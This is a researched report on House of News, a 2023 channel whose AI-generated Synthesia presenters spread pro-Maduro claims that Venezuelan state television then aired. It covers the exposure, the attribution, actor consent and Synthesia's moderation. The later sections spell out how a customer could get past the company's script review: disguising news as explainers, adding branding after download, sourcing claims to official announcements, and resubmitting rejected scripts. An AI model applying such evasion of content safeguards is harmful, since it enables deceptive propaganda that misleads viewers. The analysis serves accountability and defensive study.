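# House of News: AI-generated presenters on Venezuelan state television in 2023

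## What the videos said and how they reached state television

House of News Español was a YouTube channel that published a handful of short videos in February 2023, in the style of an American newscast. Presenters in what looked like a studio spoke English, with Spanish subtitles, about how well Venezuela was doing. The presenters were AI-generated, made with software from Synthesia, a London company. Supporters of President Nicolás Maduro's government shared the clips on Twitter and TikTok as foreign press coverage. Venezolana de Televisión (VTV), the country's main state television channel, then aired at least one of them. Cazadores de Fake News ("fake news hunters"), a Venezuelan fact-checking group, exposed the presenters as AI-generated the same month. Nobody has shown that the government wrote or paid for the scripts.

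### Venezuela in early 2023

The presenters praised an economy that was in bad shape. A local research firm cited in the Financial Times' *Deepfake ‘news’ videos ramp up misinformation in Venezuela* (2023) estimated inflation at about 350% a year. Basic food and medicine were often scarce or too expensive to buy, and more than seven million people had left the country since 2015. The government blamed international sanctions, and the newspaper agreed that the strict American sanctions of 2019 had narrowed the government's options. The newspaper also noted signs of a modest improvement, which presumably made the scripts easier to write.

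Venezuelans had few places to check such claims. *El Nacional*, a leading newspaper, had stopped printing in 2018, and in 2022 both private and state-controlled internet providers blocked independent news sites. That year 79 radio stations also closed, according to the journalist León Hernández, who spoke at a forum on disinformation covered in Diario La Región's *Foro de Medianálisis develó patrones desinformativos en Venezuela* (2023). Speakers at the forum also cited a 2017 law against "hate" that applies to social media posts and carries up to 20 years in prison.

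Social media and messaging apps had become leading channels for news in Venezuela, according to the Atlantic Council's *Venezuela a playbook for digital repression* (2024). Ordinary users favoured Instagram and Facebook, and TikTok was growing. Journalists and politicians went to Twitter for breaking news, so a television host reading from it looked fairly normal. El País' *They’re not TV anchors, they’re avatars* (2023) describes the state channel VTV as the Maduro administration's main broadcasting mouthpiece.

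### How a typed script becomes a newsreader

Synthesia sells avatars, which are digital likenesses that speak a customer's script. They are usually built from footage of real actors, who consent and are paid. The company uses deep learning (software that finds patterns in large amounts of example data) to produce new footage in which the actor appears to say words they never spoke. A customer chooses a face and a voice from more than a hundred languages and accents, then types the script. The software generates the speech and matches the lip movements to it. Making a video can take less than ten minutes.

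Noah and Daren, the two presenters named in most reports, were stock avatars from the supplier's catalogue, which many customers could use. In *Venezuela, China, Biden and extraterrestrials* (2023), the French news agency AFP counted 93 avatars in the catalogue, while El País put the number at more than a hundred. Some were dressed as television hosts, and others looked like a doctor, a builder in a hard hat or Santa Claus.

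The videos cost about $30 a month to make, Vice reported, and required no video production skills. Faking an American newsreader had previously required an American, or an actor who could sound like one, and a studio or something like it.

Semafor's *AI avatars are spreading pro-Venezuela propaganda* (2023) reported that Noah's speech was slightly out of sync with his mouth. Vice pointed out poor grammar and odd vocabulary, such as "paradisiacal" for a beach. The software caused the sync problem, but the poor grammar came from the customer's script, since an avatar reads whatever text it is given. "Paradisiacal" looks like a carryover from Spanish, where *paradisíaco* is common in tourist brochures.

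### Noah, Daren and Emma

Vice found five videos on the channel, and press reports describe three of them in some detail. The rest of the output is less well documented. Vice mentions a video promoting Venezuela's new baseball stadium, which may be the same as Daren's baseball report, and the American intelligence firm Nisos found commentary on El Salvador's crackdown on organised crime.

The source was invented in every case. House of News had no newsroom, and no reporter had researched the claims. A fake presenter can still read out an accurate figure, so the claims need to be checked separately.

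Noah, a blond man with an American accent, presents a video called "Venezuela and its economy, myth or reality?" He begins by saying he wants to learn whether the country is "really as destroyed as the media has claimed for years". He offers little evidence beyond demand for holidays, saying that hotels were filling up for Carnival, travel agencies had no places left, and Venezuelans were keen to spend. He then suggests that the media may have exaggerated the poverty. About half of the nearly two-minute video shows a mobile phone on which somebody goes through the prices of all-inclusive holiday packages, in Spanish.

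The Financial Times called the story fake, but the false part is its conclusion that foreign journalists had made up the crisis. Nobody seems to have tested the claim about bookings, which may even have been right, because the minority with money to spend can fill the beach hotels of a very poor country. The video came out while Venezuela was still preparing for Carnival, so at best it could describe reservations, not how the holiday went. Diálogo's *Artificial Intelligence, the Venezuelan Regime's New Scam* sets the video against reports that more than 90% of the population lived below the poverty line. Diálogo is a US military magazine and unsympathetic to Maduro, but 350% inflation and seven million emigrants are enough to refute the video's conclusion without it.

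The channel's avatars also called Venezuela one of the most visited destinations in Latin America. Misbar's *The dark side of AI propaganda in Venezuela* (2023), a fact-checking article that draws on reporting by *The Washington Post*, notes that this closely matched the message of Maduro, who had recently described tourism as the "secret weapon" of an economic rebirth. The article gives no visitor numbers to check the claim against. The resemblance shows that the script followed Maduro's line, but it doesn't establish who wrote the script.

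Daren, a Black presenter, covers the Caribbean Series, a professional baseball tournament that Caracas had hosted earlier that month. He says fans spent $10 million on tickets and $7 million on food. These are the most precise claims on the channel and the hardest to judge. AFP found that no official figures existed, so the numbers were unsupported but could not be disproved either.

Even if the numbers were right, they would not show whether Venezuela made money from the tournament. Ticket and food sales are only revenue, and El País noted that the government had never disclosed what it cost to build two stadiums in record time.

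The source of the numbers is a little clearer. Nisos' *Venezuelan Marketing Specialist Behind AI-Generated Journalists Linked to Known Disinformation Network* (2023) compared Daren's report with a video that a Venezuelan marketer had posted on his own accounts several days earlier, and found matching wording and sales statistics. Whatever the marketer's own source was, the figures were circulating inside Venezuela before the supposedly American newsreader presented them.

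Emma's video was about the opposition. Juan Guaidó had led a rival "interim government" against Maduro from 2019 until the opposition dissolved it shortly before the videos appeared. Emma's script implicates the interim government in the alleged mismanagement of $152 million and ends with the line that "Venezuelans do not actually feel there is any opposition to the government". Vice describes what is almost certainly the same video, but rounds the sum to $150 million and says Guaidó allegedly spent it.

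Accusing a political body of spending $152 million is different from accusing it of mismanaging the money. The Financial Times also called this story fake but did not break down the sum, so its article does not settle whether the figure had any basis. The closing line describes how a whole population feels without a survey to support it. In those same weeks, Venezuelans were campaigning online for higher wages, and the government was responding with its own hashtags.

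### From YouTube to VTV

The baseball report can be traced further than the others. The marketer's video came out in February, and the House of News version went up on YouTube several days later.

Then somebody paid to promote the channel's videos. Caracas Chronicles' *Machine Learning From the Revolution* describes Noah and Daren appearing as advertisements all over YouTube that month. El País also reported paid advertising, though its wording could refer to TikTok. Either way, whoever ran the channel had a budget beyond the $30 subscription, and some of its hundreds of thousands of views were probably bought.

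Minor pro-government personalities then shared the clips on Twitter and TikTok and, according to Vice, touted them as good press from foreign outlets, so other people were now vouching for the clips' false origin. The reposts also separated the clips from the YouTube channel, where viewers could have noticed that a supposed American newsroom had only a few videos.

The government already worked hard to steer discussion on the social media where these accounts posted. Each morning the communications ministry's Twitter account put out a hashtag for the day, and many paid users and automated accounts pushed it up the rankings. El País found a Telegram group of 740 such users discussing that week's bonus of between $3 and $5. ProBox, which monitors political trends on social media, counted more than ten million messages tied to the governing movement in one week and judged 96.5% of them manipulated.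 El País described this operation alongside the House of News clips but did not trace the clips' spread to it, and the accounts that Vice mentions could have picked them up unprompted.

The videos reached state television last. Adrián González, the director of Cazadores de Fake News, told Vice that VTV's hosts played them on their programmes directly from tweets. AFP named Barry Cartaya, a well-known VTV presenter, as one of the hosts and the report on baseball revenue as one of the videos. Cartaya told viewers that people were talking about these numbers "in the United States and a large part of Latin America".

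Cazadores de Fake News opened its post warning about the baseball clip with a quote from the VTV host, "No lo dice Venezolana de Televisión, no lo dice este servidor" (roughly, "It isn't Venezolana de Televisión saying this, it isn't yours truly"). The opening, as reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Deepfake Video Featured Fictitious News Anchors Discussing Venezuela's Economy*, does not name the host, but the clip and channel match AFP's account, so it was probably Cartaya. The database's editors date the incident to 15 February 2023. If the programme aired around then, the baseball figures reached national television at most two weeks after appearing on a marketer's social media account.

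The host's disclaimer protected VTV from blame if the figures were wrong, because the channel had only shown its audience other people's figures that were circulating on social networks. González saw this protection as the purpose of the tactic. The disclaimer also made the claim more persuasive, because viewers who discount what VTV tells them about the economy might listen when its host stresses that the news comes from outsiders with no reason to flatter Venezuela.

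This is usually called information laundering, which means passing a message through intermediaries until its origin is hidden and it seems to come from an independent source. The baseball report is an unusually complete example. A Venezuelan wrote the script, a London company's software produced a video of an AI-generated American presenter reading it, Venezuelan accounts shared the video as foreign news, and Venezuelan state television showed it as evidence of what the world was saying, although nobody abroad needed to have said it.

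It is less certain how much of House of News's output VTV aired. El País and the Financial Times both refer to videos in the plural, and Caracas Chronicles reports that VTV showed both Noah's and Daren's. Only the baseball clip has both a named presenter and a record of the words that went with it. Noah's video probably aired on VTV, but the evidence is more general, and no report specifically says that Emma's did.

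### Why English, and for whom

González thought the videos were in English so that Venezuelans would recognise them as foreign. The channel's headlines, descriptions and subtitles were in Spanish, so viewers could follow the message by reading and not notice that the English was clumsy. People abroad kept telling him that the videos sounded wrong, but he said Venezuelans did not really notice and that the clips "are created for the Venezuelan public".

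María Virginia Marín, who heads ProBox, told the Financial Times that this could work even on people who knew from their own lives that the country was poor. When an English-speaking reporter on what looks like an international channel describes prosperity that viewers have never seen, they may start to wonder whether it exists and has passed them by. The same script read in Spanish by a Venezuelan presenter would have sounded like VTV's own reporting.

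Marín also believed that the videos were partly aimed abroad, to confuse the international debate about Venezuela. This is plausible, because ProBox had already seen the governments of Venezuela, Cuba and Nicaragua push hashtags together to sway opinion in other countries. The El Salvador material also makes little sense if the videos were meant only for Venezuelans.

The videos were badly made for English speakers. An American would have noticed the bad grammar at once, had no use for the subtitles, and sat through nearly a minute of untranslated-sounding holiday prices on somebody's phone. If the videos were meant for a foreign audience, it was more likely to be in Bogotá or San Salvador than in Washington, reading the same Spanish subtitles as viewers in Caracas.

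## How the presenters were exposed and who may have made the videos

Cazadores de Fake News started in 2019, when a group of Venezuelan friends began sharing reliable news on WhatsApp during the country's long blackouts. Members kept asking where the rumours in their chats came from, and the group's *Manual Cazadores* (2023) describes how it began investigating them. It registered as a non-governmental organisation in Chile in 2021, according to its *About Us*. Its investigators rely on open sources, meaning material anyone can look up. These were enough to show within days that the House of News presenters were avatars, but not to identify who had typed the scripts.

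### Recognising the avatars

The first clues that Noah was AI-generated were his poor lip sync and odd English, which Misbar treats as giveaways. Neither is strong evidence, because dubbed films and badly compressed videos have the same sync problem, and a human actor reading the same script would also have said "paradisiacal". The bad English was better evidence that the channel was not really American, because an American newsroom would have corrected it.

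Investigators reportedly also ran the faces through PimEyes, a search engine that uses a photograph of a face to find other pictures of it online. If a supposed news anchor turns up in a company's training video under another name, he probably isn't a journalist. He could still be an actor who was filmed for both videos, because a face search can't distinguish an actor reading a script from software imitating that actor.

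The match with Synthesia's catalogue was much stronger. Noah and Daren were both in it, so anyone could compare the House of News presenters with the stock avatars. Synthesia also told Vice that it had identified the customer and banned the account, which ruled out the possibility that the actors behind those avatars had filmed the reports in person.

The match did not help identify the customer, because anyone with a subscription could choose Noah. The same catalogue had supplied the presenters of Wolf News, a fake outlet that promoted the Chinese Communist Party's interests, but two campaigns can use the same supplier without being otherwise connected.

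This method also depends on the customer choosing a stock avatar. Synthesia's customers could upload their own avatars, as Caracas Chronicles noted, and these would not appear in the public catalogue. PimEyes would also fail if AI had generated the face, because there would be no earlier photographs to find. If the avatar copied a consenting person, an investigator might find that person's ordinary photographs and conclude that the presenter was real.

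Poor lip movement can reveal a custom avatar as easily as a stock one, but only until the software improves. Checking the outlet is safer, because an international news channel with only five videos and no newsroom is suspicious regardless of who presents them.

Eduardo Mosqueira, a professor at the University of A Coruña, told AFP that identifying a fake video is not difficult, but tracing its origin is much harder. He imagined it would be impossible if the makers had been "a tiny bit careful", but whoever ran House of News was not especially careful.

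### The case against the marketer

Nisos, which sells investigations to companies, tried to identify the channel's operator in May 2023 and concluded that a Venezuelan marketing specialist and video blogger had "likely" run it. The firm ranked its main clues from strongest to weakest, and the evidence weakens quickly down the list.

The best evidence that the marketer made the videos is the baseball script, which matches his earlier video too closely to be a coincidence. The footage is also similar. But his video was public, so anyone looking for good news about Venezuela could have copied it, and people willing to invent a newsroom would probably have been willing to copy a script. Both videos could also have drawn on a third text, such as a press handout. Nisos does not report a second matching script or a match with anything he had never published, either of which would make it much harder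 to believe that someone else copied him.

A transparency notice on one of the channel's social media pages placed its administrator in Venezuela, where the marketer also says he lives. The notice is good evidence against a foreign newsroom, but it does little to identify the marketer in particular, because the country had about 17.6 million internet users at the start of 2023, according to Freedom House's *Venezuela*.

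In a February video, the marketer also talked about using AI to create characters for a series about dinosaurs. This shows that he was interested in the technology and perhaps able to use it, but so were many other people in marketing that month, and typing a script into Synthesia took little skill.

Nisos also compared the House of News logo with one that the marketer had reportedly designed for an American estate agent. Both mix thick and thin strokes and use empty space to form shapes. One includes a magnifying glass in its lettering, and the other includes a house window. These similarities could come from one designer's habits, but the techniques are common enough that another designer or a template could easily have produced them.

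The clues are stronger evidence together than separately, because somebody who merely copied the script would have no reason to share the marketer's taste in logos. How much stronger depends on the order in which the analysts found them, which Nisos does not explain. If they started with the matching script and then searched the man's accounts for other resemblances, they were likely to find a few, as they would have with many Venezuelans in digital marketing.

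The rest of the evidence is about his connections, and it is more relevant to whether the state was involved than to whether he ran the channel. As of 2019, his employer had held at least three contracts with Corporación Venezolana de Guayana, a state-linked mining group. The United States sanctioned one of the group's subsidiaries that year over illicit gold mining that helped fund Maduro's government. But the contracts were about four years old when the videos appeared, and Nisos doesn't describe the work or connect it with propaganda. Having a state customer also doesn't mean that the marketing company took political orders from it.

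The marketer and the head of another company, Comunicación Digital VE, also followed each other on social media. The company head had once been the communications ministry's director of social media. Nisos had previously linked an employee of that company to a fake Twitter persona that supported Gustavo Petro, then a Colombian presidential candidate. People in the same trade often follow each other, and a mutual follow is not evidence of an order or a payment. Nisos also pointed out that the marketer's employer had once used a page name ending in "Digital VE", like the other company's, though VE is the usual abbreviation for Venezuela.

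That is weak evidence for the report's title, which links him to a "known disinformation network". Nisos is more careful in the text, where it writes that its researchers "did not directly tie" the channel to the government and cautions in a disclaimer that its assessments "should not necessarily be construed as fact". The marketer is a reasonable lead, mostly because of the script, but he is a private person and the report includes no reply from him.

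### Whether the government ordered the videos

According to Nisos, the government denied any relationship between House of News and VTV. Read literally, the denial is narrow, because an official could have paid for the videos without VTV's involvement.

On 22 February, while reviewing the Carnival holiday at an event that VTV broadcast, Maduro joked about the Spanish newspaper's report on the avatars. "I am a digital robot, the people are a digital robot," he said, as quoted in Spanish in El Comercio's *Presidente de Venezuela se aferra a salvar la economía con turismo internacional* (2023). He also claimed that hotels had been almost 100% full, much as Noah had. AFP quotes another line from that month: "It is not artificial intelligence, it is popular intelligence."

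Maduro's phrase "popular intelligence" suggests that ordinary supporters made the clips, but he offered no evidence for this. His reply also reveals little about the government's role, since he would probably have denied involvement even if his government had ordered the clips.

Adrián González of Cazadores suspected "an organized strategy" but told Vice that he could not directly attribute the videos to the government because covert operations are designed to leave no link. He is right that a missing link doesn't clear the government, but it isn't evidence against the government either, because there would also be no link if the government had nothing to do with the videos. If anything, the failure to find a link should make it slightly less likely that the government commissioned them, since covert operations sometimes leave one.

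Some state operations have been traced through payments or insiders. Cazadores de Fake News attributes the network behind the communications ministry's daily hashtags to the state, whose benefits platform, Sistema Patria, paid the members. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2023* (2023) reports that an employee of Mind Force, an Israeli company behind a network of accounts in Angola, publicly disclosed that the Angolan government was a client. Nobody has produced a payment record or a witness of this kind for House of News.

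It is still quite possible that the government commissioned the videos. The scripts followed Maduro's line, somebody paid for advertising, and VTV was quick to use the videos. The Financial Times reported that YouTube suspended House of News along with four other accounts that had shared government-aligned misinformation. The same operator may have run all five, or YouTube may have dealt with similar channels together.

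Hiring a contractor would also have been normal practice. Freedom House describes officials around the world paying public relations firms and influencers to spread false content, partly so they can deny responsibility. In Venezuela in 2021, a marketing firm helped create at least 22 fake news sites that smeared two journalists investigating the businessman Alex Saab. When Cazadores de Fake News exposed the network, the firm took the sites down the same day and said it had only been an intermediary. Caracas Chronicles' *The Network of Fake News Sites Amplifying Delcy* (2026) reports that investigators found traces of an Argentine firm behind Hispan Online, a network promoting Venezuela's acting president. These cases make it plausible that House of News had a hidden client, but they are not evidence that it did.

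The marketer had posted the baseball script on his own accounts before it appeared on the channel. If he did run the channel, a secret commission seems less likely, since someone hired to work covertly would have had reason to avoid using his own accounts. It seems more likely that he made the first video because he liked the message or wanted an audience, and then tried it again with an American-looking presenter. Nisos found that his accounts were politically aligned with the government.

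A supporter or contractor acting alone would not have needed much help. The software was cheap, and VTV's hosts could have found the clips on Twitter without knowing who had made them. González told Vice that the propaganda system "feeds on any type of content that could be useful" to the government's narratives. The advertising is harder to explain, because a lone supporter would have had to pay for it. Nobody has published what it cost, so it is impossible to say whether one person could have afforded it.

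The channel may also have been a business. The holiday prices in Noah's video look a lot like an advertisement, and fake news outlets in the region sell disguised advertising, according to Cazadores de Fake News. A marketer might also have wanted to show potential clients what AI presenters could do. But press reports name no travel company that stood to gain, and Emma's attack on the opposition promoted no product. A purely commercial motive seems unlikely. It is more plausible that the creator was a marketer who supported the government and hoped the videos would bring in work.

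On this evidence, the simplest explanation is that a supporter or contractor acted alone, because it doesn't require a client whom nobody has found, but little else supports it. Synthesia's customer records and the advertising accounts could answer many of the remaining questions. Synthesia said it had identified the user, but it has not published a name in the coverage of the case. In a similar case from Burkina Faso, it refused to reveal the customer's identity, according to a Vice video embedded in PetaPixel's *Venezuelan Government is Using Deepfaked Presenters to Spread Disinformation* (2023). Even if the user were named, that person might be a contractor, and investigators would still have to find out who, if anyone, had paid for the work.

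### How the press assigned responsibility

Vice wrote that it was "not clear" whether the Maduro administration had been involved in making the videos. That was accurate in early 2023, and the government's involvement was still unclear after the Nisos report.

El País went further, reporting in its headline that "Venezuela" was using AI-generated propaganda. It wrote that Cazadores de Fake News had warned of a "state-sponsored disinformation campaign by Chavismo", the political movement named after former president Hugo Chávez. Héctor Mazarri of Cazadores was more cautious in a direct quote, describing "an organized attempt to push certain narratives favorable to the government". A group of supporters could also have made such an attempt.

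Other outlets then reported state involvement without qualification. PetaPixel, citing El País, opened by stating that Venezuela's government was using the presenters. Misbar wrote that VTV was spreading good news "through a YouTube channel called 'House of News'", as if the broadcaster ran the channel.

The Financial Times called the videos a new frontier in "Venezuela's campaign of propaganda and misinformation". "Venezuela" could mean the government, its supporters or the whole media system, so the phrase suggests state authorship without asserting it. Elsewhere in the article, the newspaper used the term "government-aligned", which is easier to defend.

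Freedom House wrote in its global report that Venezuelan state media had "used social media to distribute" the videos, but their spread from Twitter to television is better documented. A photo caption in the same report wrongly credits Synthesia with creating the channel. Freedom House's country report is more careful, referring to an AI-generated "progovernment disinformation campaign", which leaves open who made it. The evidence supports calling House of News a pro-government channel, probably run from Venezuela, whose videos were broadcast on state television.

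## How Synthesia responded and whether its rules would stop the videos now

Synthesia's terms of service barred every customer from making political videos, so it banned this one without having to settle whether the Venezuelan government was involved. YouTube suspended the channel in March 2023. By then, VTV had aired the baseball clip.

The date of the ban is unclear. Synthesia told the Financial Times that it banned the customer as soon as one of its employees found the video on Twitter. But Synthesia did not confirm to Vice whether the videos broke its rules, and it announced the ban only after Vice published its article. Both accounts could be true if the employee found the video that same week. If Synthesia had already banned the customer when Vice contacted it, though, it had little reason not to say so. It more likely acted after journalists started asking. Semafor had named the company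 in a report on 21 February.

The Irish Times' *Deep fake news videos ramp up misinformation in Venezuela*, published on 17 March 2023, dates YouTube's suspensions to the previous week. The reason for them is less certain. Synthesia did not mention reporting the channel to YouTube in its statements to Vice or the Financial Times, and YouTube could have acted on the press coverage or on anyone's complaint.

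The ban stopped the customer from making more videos with that account, but the customer still had the finished files. YouTube could remove its own copies but not the ones on Twitter, where VTV's hosts had found the clips.

### Why the scripts passed review

Synthesia moderates content by checking scripts before it generates videos. Social networks mostly wait until somebody reports a video that is already online. Checking first is better when it works, because there is never a video to spread. But the reviewer doesn't know what channel the video will appear on or who will pass it off as foreign news.

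Synthesia's terms prohibited "political, sexual, personal, criminal and discriminatory content", according to Popular Science's *This fictitious news show is entirely produced by AI and deepfakes*, and a team of four monitored what customers made. Synthesia was producing about 10,000 videos a month, so each of the four would have had to review roughly 120 per working day to check them all.

They would also have needed to know a lot about foreign politics. In videos that spread through African WhatsApp groups and Facebook in January 2023, Synthesia avatars speaking as Americans urged support for Burkina Faso's "authorities of the transition". The phrase sounds harmless to anyone who doesn't know that those authorities had seized power in a coup. Victor Riparbelli, Synthesia's chief executive, told Vice that the scripts contained no explicit language and required "deep contextual understanding".

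His explanation also fits Noah's script, which could pass for a holiday promotion, and Daren's, which is about baseball revenue. It doesn't fit Emma's, which accuses the opposition of financial mismanagement. That accusation is plainly political, and a reviewer could have rejected it without knowing whether it was true.

Synthesia had also had warnings. The Financial Times reported that political disinformation made with its software had circulated in Mali in January, though these may have been the Burkina Faso videos. Then Graphika, an American firm that analyses social media, found the Wolf News presenters. Its researchers at first took them for paid actors, according to The Record's *Deepfake news anchors spread Chinese propaganda on social media*. One video criticised the American government over gun violence and another called for closer ties between the United States and China. *Disinformation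 groups used AI to spread propaganda* notes that neither had more than several hundred views. Even so, Wolf News had already shown that customers could use the avatars to invent a news channel.

The company's ethics guidelines promised to release the product only to "trusted clients" after internal screening, which seems inconsistent with offering a $30 subscription. When the Financial Times asked why the screening had failed, Synthesia said its moderators could now see whether a customer's earlier requests had been rejected. Presumably they could not see this before, so a customer whose script was rejected could submit another without moderators knowing about the first.

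Synthesia gave a fuller explanation two years later. In AFP's *They sold their likeness to AI platforms -- and regretted it* (2025), its head of corporate affairs, Alexandru Voica, said a few videos had got through partly because of a gap in enforcement for "factually accurate but polarizing type content", exaggerated claims and propaganda. He was responding to the Burkina Faso case, but Noah's script also combined a possibly accurate claim about bookings with an exaggerated conclusion. Synthesia's written ban on political content had no exception for accurate statements, so the gap was in how the company applied it.

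### How the rules changed

In March 2023 Synthesia told the Financial Times that it had banned all news-style content, introduced a digital watermark identifying videos as AI-generated, and tightened its review of each video. The news ban was the most useful of these measures against videos like House of News, because a reviewer in London can recognise a newscast much more easily than a false claim about Venezuelan hotels.

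It was also too broad to last, because real news organisations wanted to use avatars too. By August 2024, the company allowed news-like content from enterprise accounts (its plan for larger organisations), but organisations outside the news business could not use stock avatars for media reporting. Synthesia's *Navigating the complexities of content moderation* (2024) also describes a ban on using stock avatars to deliver political opinion, and says Graphika's findings prompted the new restrictions.

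In October 2024 Synthesia limited all political content to enterprise customers using custom avatars. Voica (2024), in *Introducing new guidelines for political content on Synthesia*, wrote that the change would make political messages more transparent, reduce deception and misuse, and protect the platform's integrity. Enterprise customers have to verify their identity, which keeps out anonymous propagandists. A custom avatar was then a likeness of a real, consenting user, so the face on screen would help identify who was behind the message.

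By April 2026, the custom avatar had become a weaker safeguard because customers could design one with an AI-generated face, which identifies nobody. Voica (2026), in *New security, privacy, and product policy updates for Synthesia 3.0*, wrote that custom avatars follow "a more relaxed set of rules" than stock avatars because they don't use a hired actor's likeness. He also wrote that moderation standards are the same for every type of avatar. Both statements can be true if Synthesia bans the same harmful content for all avatars but lets custom ones cover more subjects, which is roughly how its news policy works.

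Under the same update, customers whose videos fail moderation can edit and resubmit them. Previously, they could lose the whole video, including earlier versions. Voica wrote that the old penalty was too blunt for customers who had made an honest mistake or misunderstood a policy. Allowing resubmission is fair to these customers, but it also lets propagandists find out which phrases to remove.

### The tourism and baseball scripts under the current policy

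*Media Reporting (News)*, by Jess Diaz-Gomes, sets out Synthesia's current guidance for news scripts. Customers may use stock avatars for journalism training, internal company updates and "factual, sourced explainers". To report on current events or matters of public interest, they need an enterprise plan and a custom avatar, which can have an AI-generated face. No customer may publish unverified claims, and the guidance warns against divisive language that could be read as propaganda.

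If the House of News customer came back with a cheap subscription and chose Noah again, Synthesia's rules should block both the tourism and baseball scripts, because they report on current events for the public. The tourism script should be blocked even if every hotel in Venezuela really was full. In an outside test in 2024, Synthesia refused a factually accurate current-affairs video, which is some evidence that it enforces this rule.

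The customer could try to disguise the tourism script as an explainer or a travel promotion. Without the opening line about what the media has claimed, the script would be a list of destinations and prices. The customer could add the House of News logo and the phone footage after downloading the video, when Synthesia would no longer be checking it. The baseball script would be harder to disguise because it contains little besides the revenue figures, which would need a source.

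With a custom avatar on an enterprise plan, the format is allowed, so the decision depends on the claims. Daren's sales figures should still fail as written, because no official data backed them. But the customer could fix this by finding an official to announce them. Diaz-Gomes suggests replacing a rumour about an organisation with what it "has publicly announced". A script that accurately reported a minister's announcement would therefore be properly sourced, even if the minister had made the number up. This is a serious weakness when the propaganda favours a government, because the government can supply its own sources.

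Noah's claim about bookings could get through in the same way, since Maduro said that the hotels were almost full. Noah's suggestion that the media had exaggerated the poverty is more likely to be rejected. It resembles "The mainstream media won't tell you this, but...", an example in the guidance of what customers should rewrite, and a strict reviewer might also call it propaganda. Without that suggestion, the video would be a cheerful report about Carnival, which would be difficult to reject. It would still be useful to VTV, because an apparent foreigner would be praising the Venezuelan economy.

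The enterprise plan's identity check might therefore deter the customer more than the content rules would. Somebody who wanted to stay hidden, perhaps the marketer whom Nisos suspected, would have to give Synthesia a verifiable name or find a company willing to apply. Viewers would still not see that name, and an AI-generated presenter would not help them work out who was behind the video. Synthesia identified the House of News customer in 2023, but the public did not learn who it was.

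Synthesia's current rules would probably stop the House of News videos as they were made in 2023, but probably not a better-funded customer who was willing to pass verification and tone down the scripts. This assumes that Synthesia applies its rules correctly, which it did not do with Emma's script.

### What the moderation figures leave out

Synthesia's automated tools checked about 11.5 million pieces of content in 2025 and removed 841,957, according to *Why we're partnering with Cinder* (Voica, 2026), which announces a deal with a moderation software company. The tools removed about 7% of the content they checked, up from about 5% in 2024. Synthesia also closed 787 accounts for repeated violations.

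The same announcement gives two totals for the items moderators reviewed in 2025, 382,792 and 441,086, and reports 70,272 removals with each. The Next Web's *Synthesia partners with Cinder to scale moderation before a frame renders* (2026) repeated both totals without explaining the difference. The larger total is better for comparing years because Voica compares it with 792,586 items in 2024, which matches the "nearly 793,000" in Voica's *Introducing Futuresafe, our new responsible creation report* (2025). The smaller total may leave out some category of review, but Synthesia gives no definition that would confirm this. The choice matters little here, since human review fell by about 44% on the larger total and 52% on the smaller one, and moderators rejected between 16% and 18% of what they saw.

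None of these numbers measures how much propaganda gets through. A script that passes review counts as acceptable unless somebody later complains, so the House of News videos would have counted as acceptable until an employee saw one on Twitter. The growth in removals doesn't measure it either, since it could come from more abuse, more customers or stricter filters. To estimate how much it misses, Synthesia would need people who know the countries involved to recheck a random sample of approved videos.

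The figures are better evidence that Synthesia sometimes blocks legitimate videos. Customers made 12,450 appeals in 2025, and Synthesia reversed its decision in about 31% of them, up from 21.5% the year before. People who think they were treated unfairly are more likely to appeal, so this is not the error rate for all removals. But it fits Voica's admission in April 2026 that the company's deliberately strict filters sometimes blocked legitimate videos.

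Tests with prepared scripts come closer to measuring what the system misses. In 2024 Synthesia hired Risky Business Solutions, whose two experts had worked for the National Security Agency and in US Air Force influence operations, to spend a month trying to get harmful videos through. By Synthesia's account, the system caught every attempt at polarising news-like content. One video with Covid-19 misinformation got through because a human moderator mistakenly approved it after the software had flagged it. The result is encouraging, though Synthesia paid for the test and did not say how many scripts the experts tried.

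RTBF, Belgium's French-language public broadcaster, tested several AI video tools for a 2026 investigation into online scams. Voica wrote that Synthesia blocked political propaganda, racist content, cryptocurrency scams and deepfakes of people who had not consented, while several competitors generated all four. This summary comes from Synthesia, though RTBF had no commercial reason to favor the company. Blatant propaganda is also easier to block than a mild script about hotel bookings.

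The competitors' results may matter more than Synthesia's. AFP also found a platform on which one of its journalists could make an avatar say outrageous things. A customer rejected by Synthesia could go there or hire a human actor. Strict rules at one supplier protect the actors in its catalogue and give its reputation some protection, but they do little for Venezuelan viewers as long as another supplier will accept the same script.

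### Dan Dewhirst and the consent of the actors

Dan Dewhirst, a British actor who had appeared in *Prometheus*, was one of the faces in the Venezuelan videos. He was probably the model for Noah. Far Out's *How did British actor Dan Dewhirst become the face* describes a script claiming that the media had exaggerated Venezuela's financial troubles, which matches Noah's script. The magazine calls the video a fake CNN report, which seems to be a mistake.

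According to Far Out, Dewhirst signed with Synthesia in 2021, when the pandemic had left actors with little work. International Business Times' *Actor Sells Likeness To AI Firm* gives the year as 2022, but 2021 fits better with Far Out's account that two years passed before he saw the video. He was worried about the contract's scope, so he consulted his agent, his union and lawyers. Synthesia assured him that nobody would use his avatar for illegal or unsavoury purposes. "I'm literally the face of fake news," he said after somebody sent him the video, in comments to the entertainment news site Deadline.

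Dewhirst had consented to the avatar, and he had been told that the company would keep it away from this kind of use. The contract is not public, so it is uncertain whether that assurance was a binding term. Voica (2025), in *Synthesia launches talent experience program*, wrote that actors license their likeness for three years for a flat fee. Connor Yeates, whose avatar promoted Burkina Faso's military ruler, received €4,600. An actor who signs such a contract lets strangers write his lines and does not approve each script.

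Dewhirst told The Guardian in October 2024 that he might have lost clients and that the episode had damaged his mental health, as Futurism reported. Mark Torres, a creative director who had also modelled for Synthesia, feared people would think he was "involved in the coup" after seeing his avatar promote military rule. Synthesia replied that it explains its terms and safeguards to actors at the start. That answers the charge that the company hid how the technology worked, but not Dewhirst's complaint that the safeguards had failed. Dewhirst called for "cast iron safeguards" across the industry in a statement through Equity, the British actors' union.

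Actors have somewhat better terms now. They can withdraw at any time, and Synthesia then deletes the avatar so that customers cannot use it in new videos. Customers may not use stock avatars in paid social media advertising, or show videos of them on broadcast media without a separate release. House of News would have broken both rules by advertising on YouTube and appearing on VTV. But Synthesia can enforce these rules only against its own customers, and VTV could play a clip from Twitter without having agreed to them.

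Withdrawing does not remove existing videos either. Under Synthesia's *Content Integrity Policy*, a person can ask the company to take down content that violates their privacy, but the company cannot guarantee removal from outside platforms. A takedown also can't correct what viewers already believe about the man on screen. The articles exposing the videos showed the avatars' faces too, so they could lead more people to associate Dewhirst with Venezuelan propaganda, even though journalists had proved that he never said any of it.

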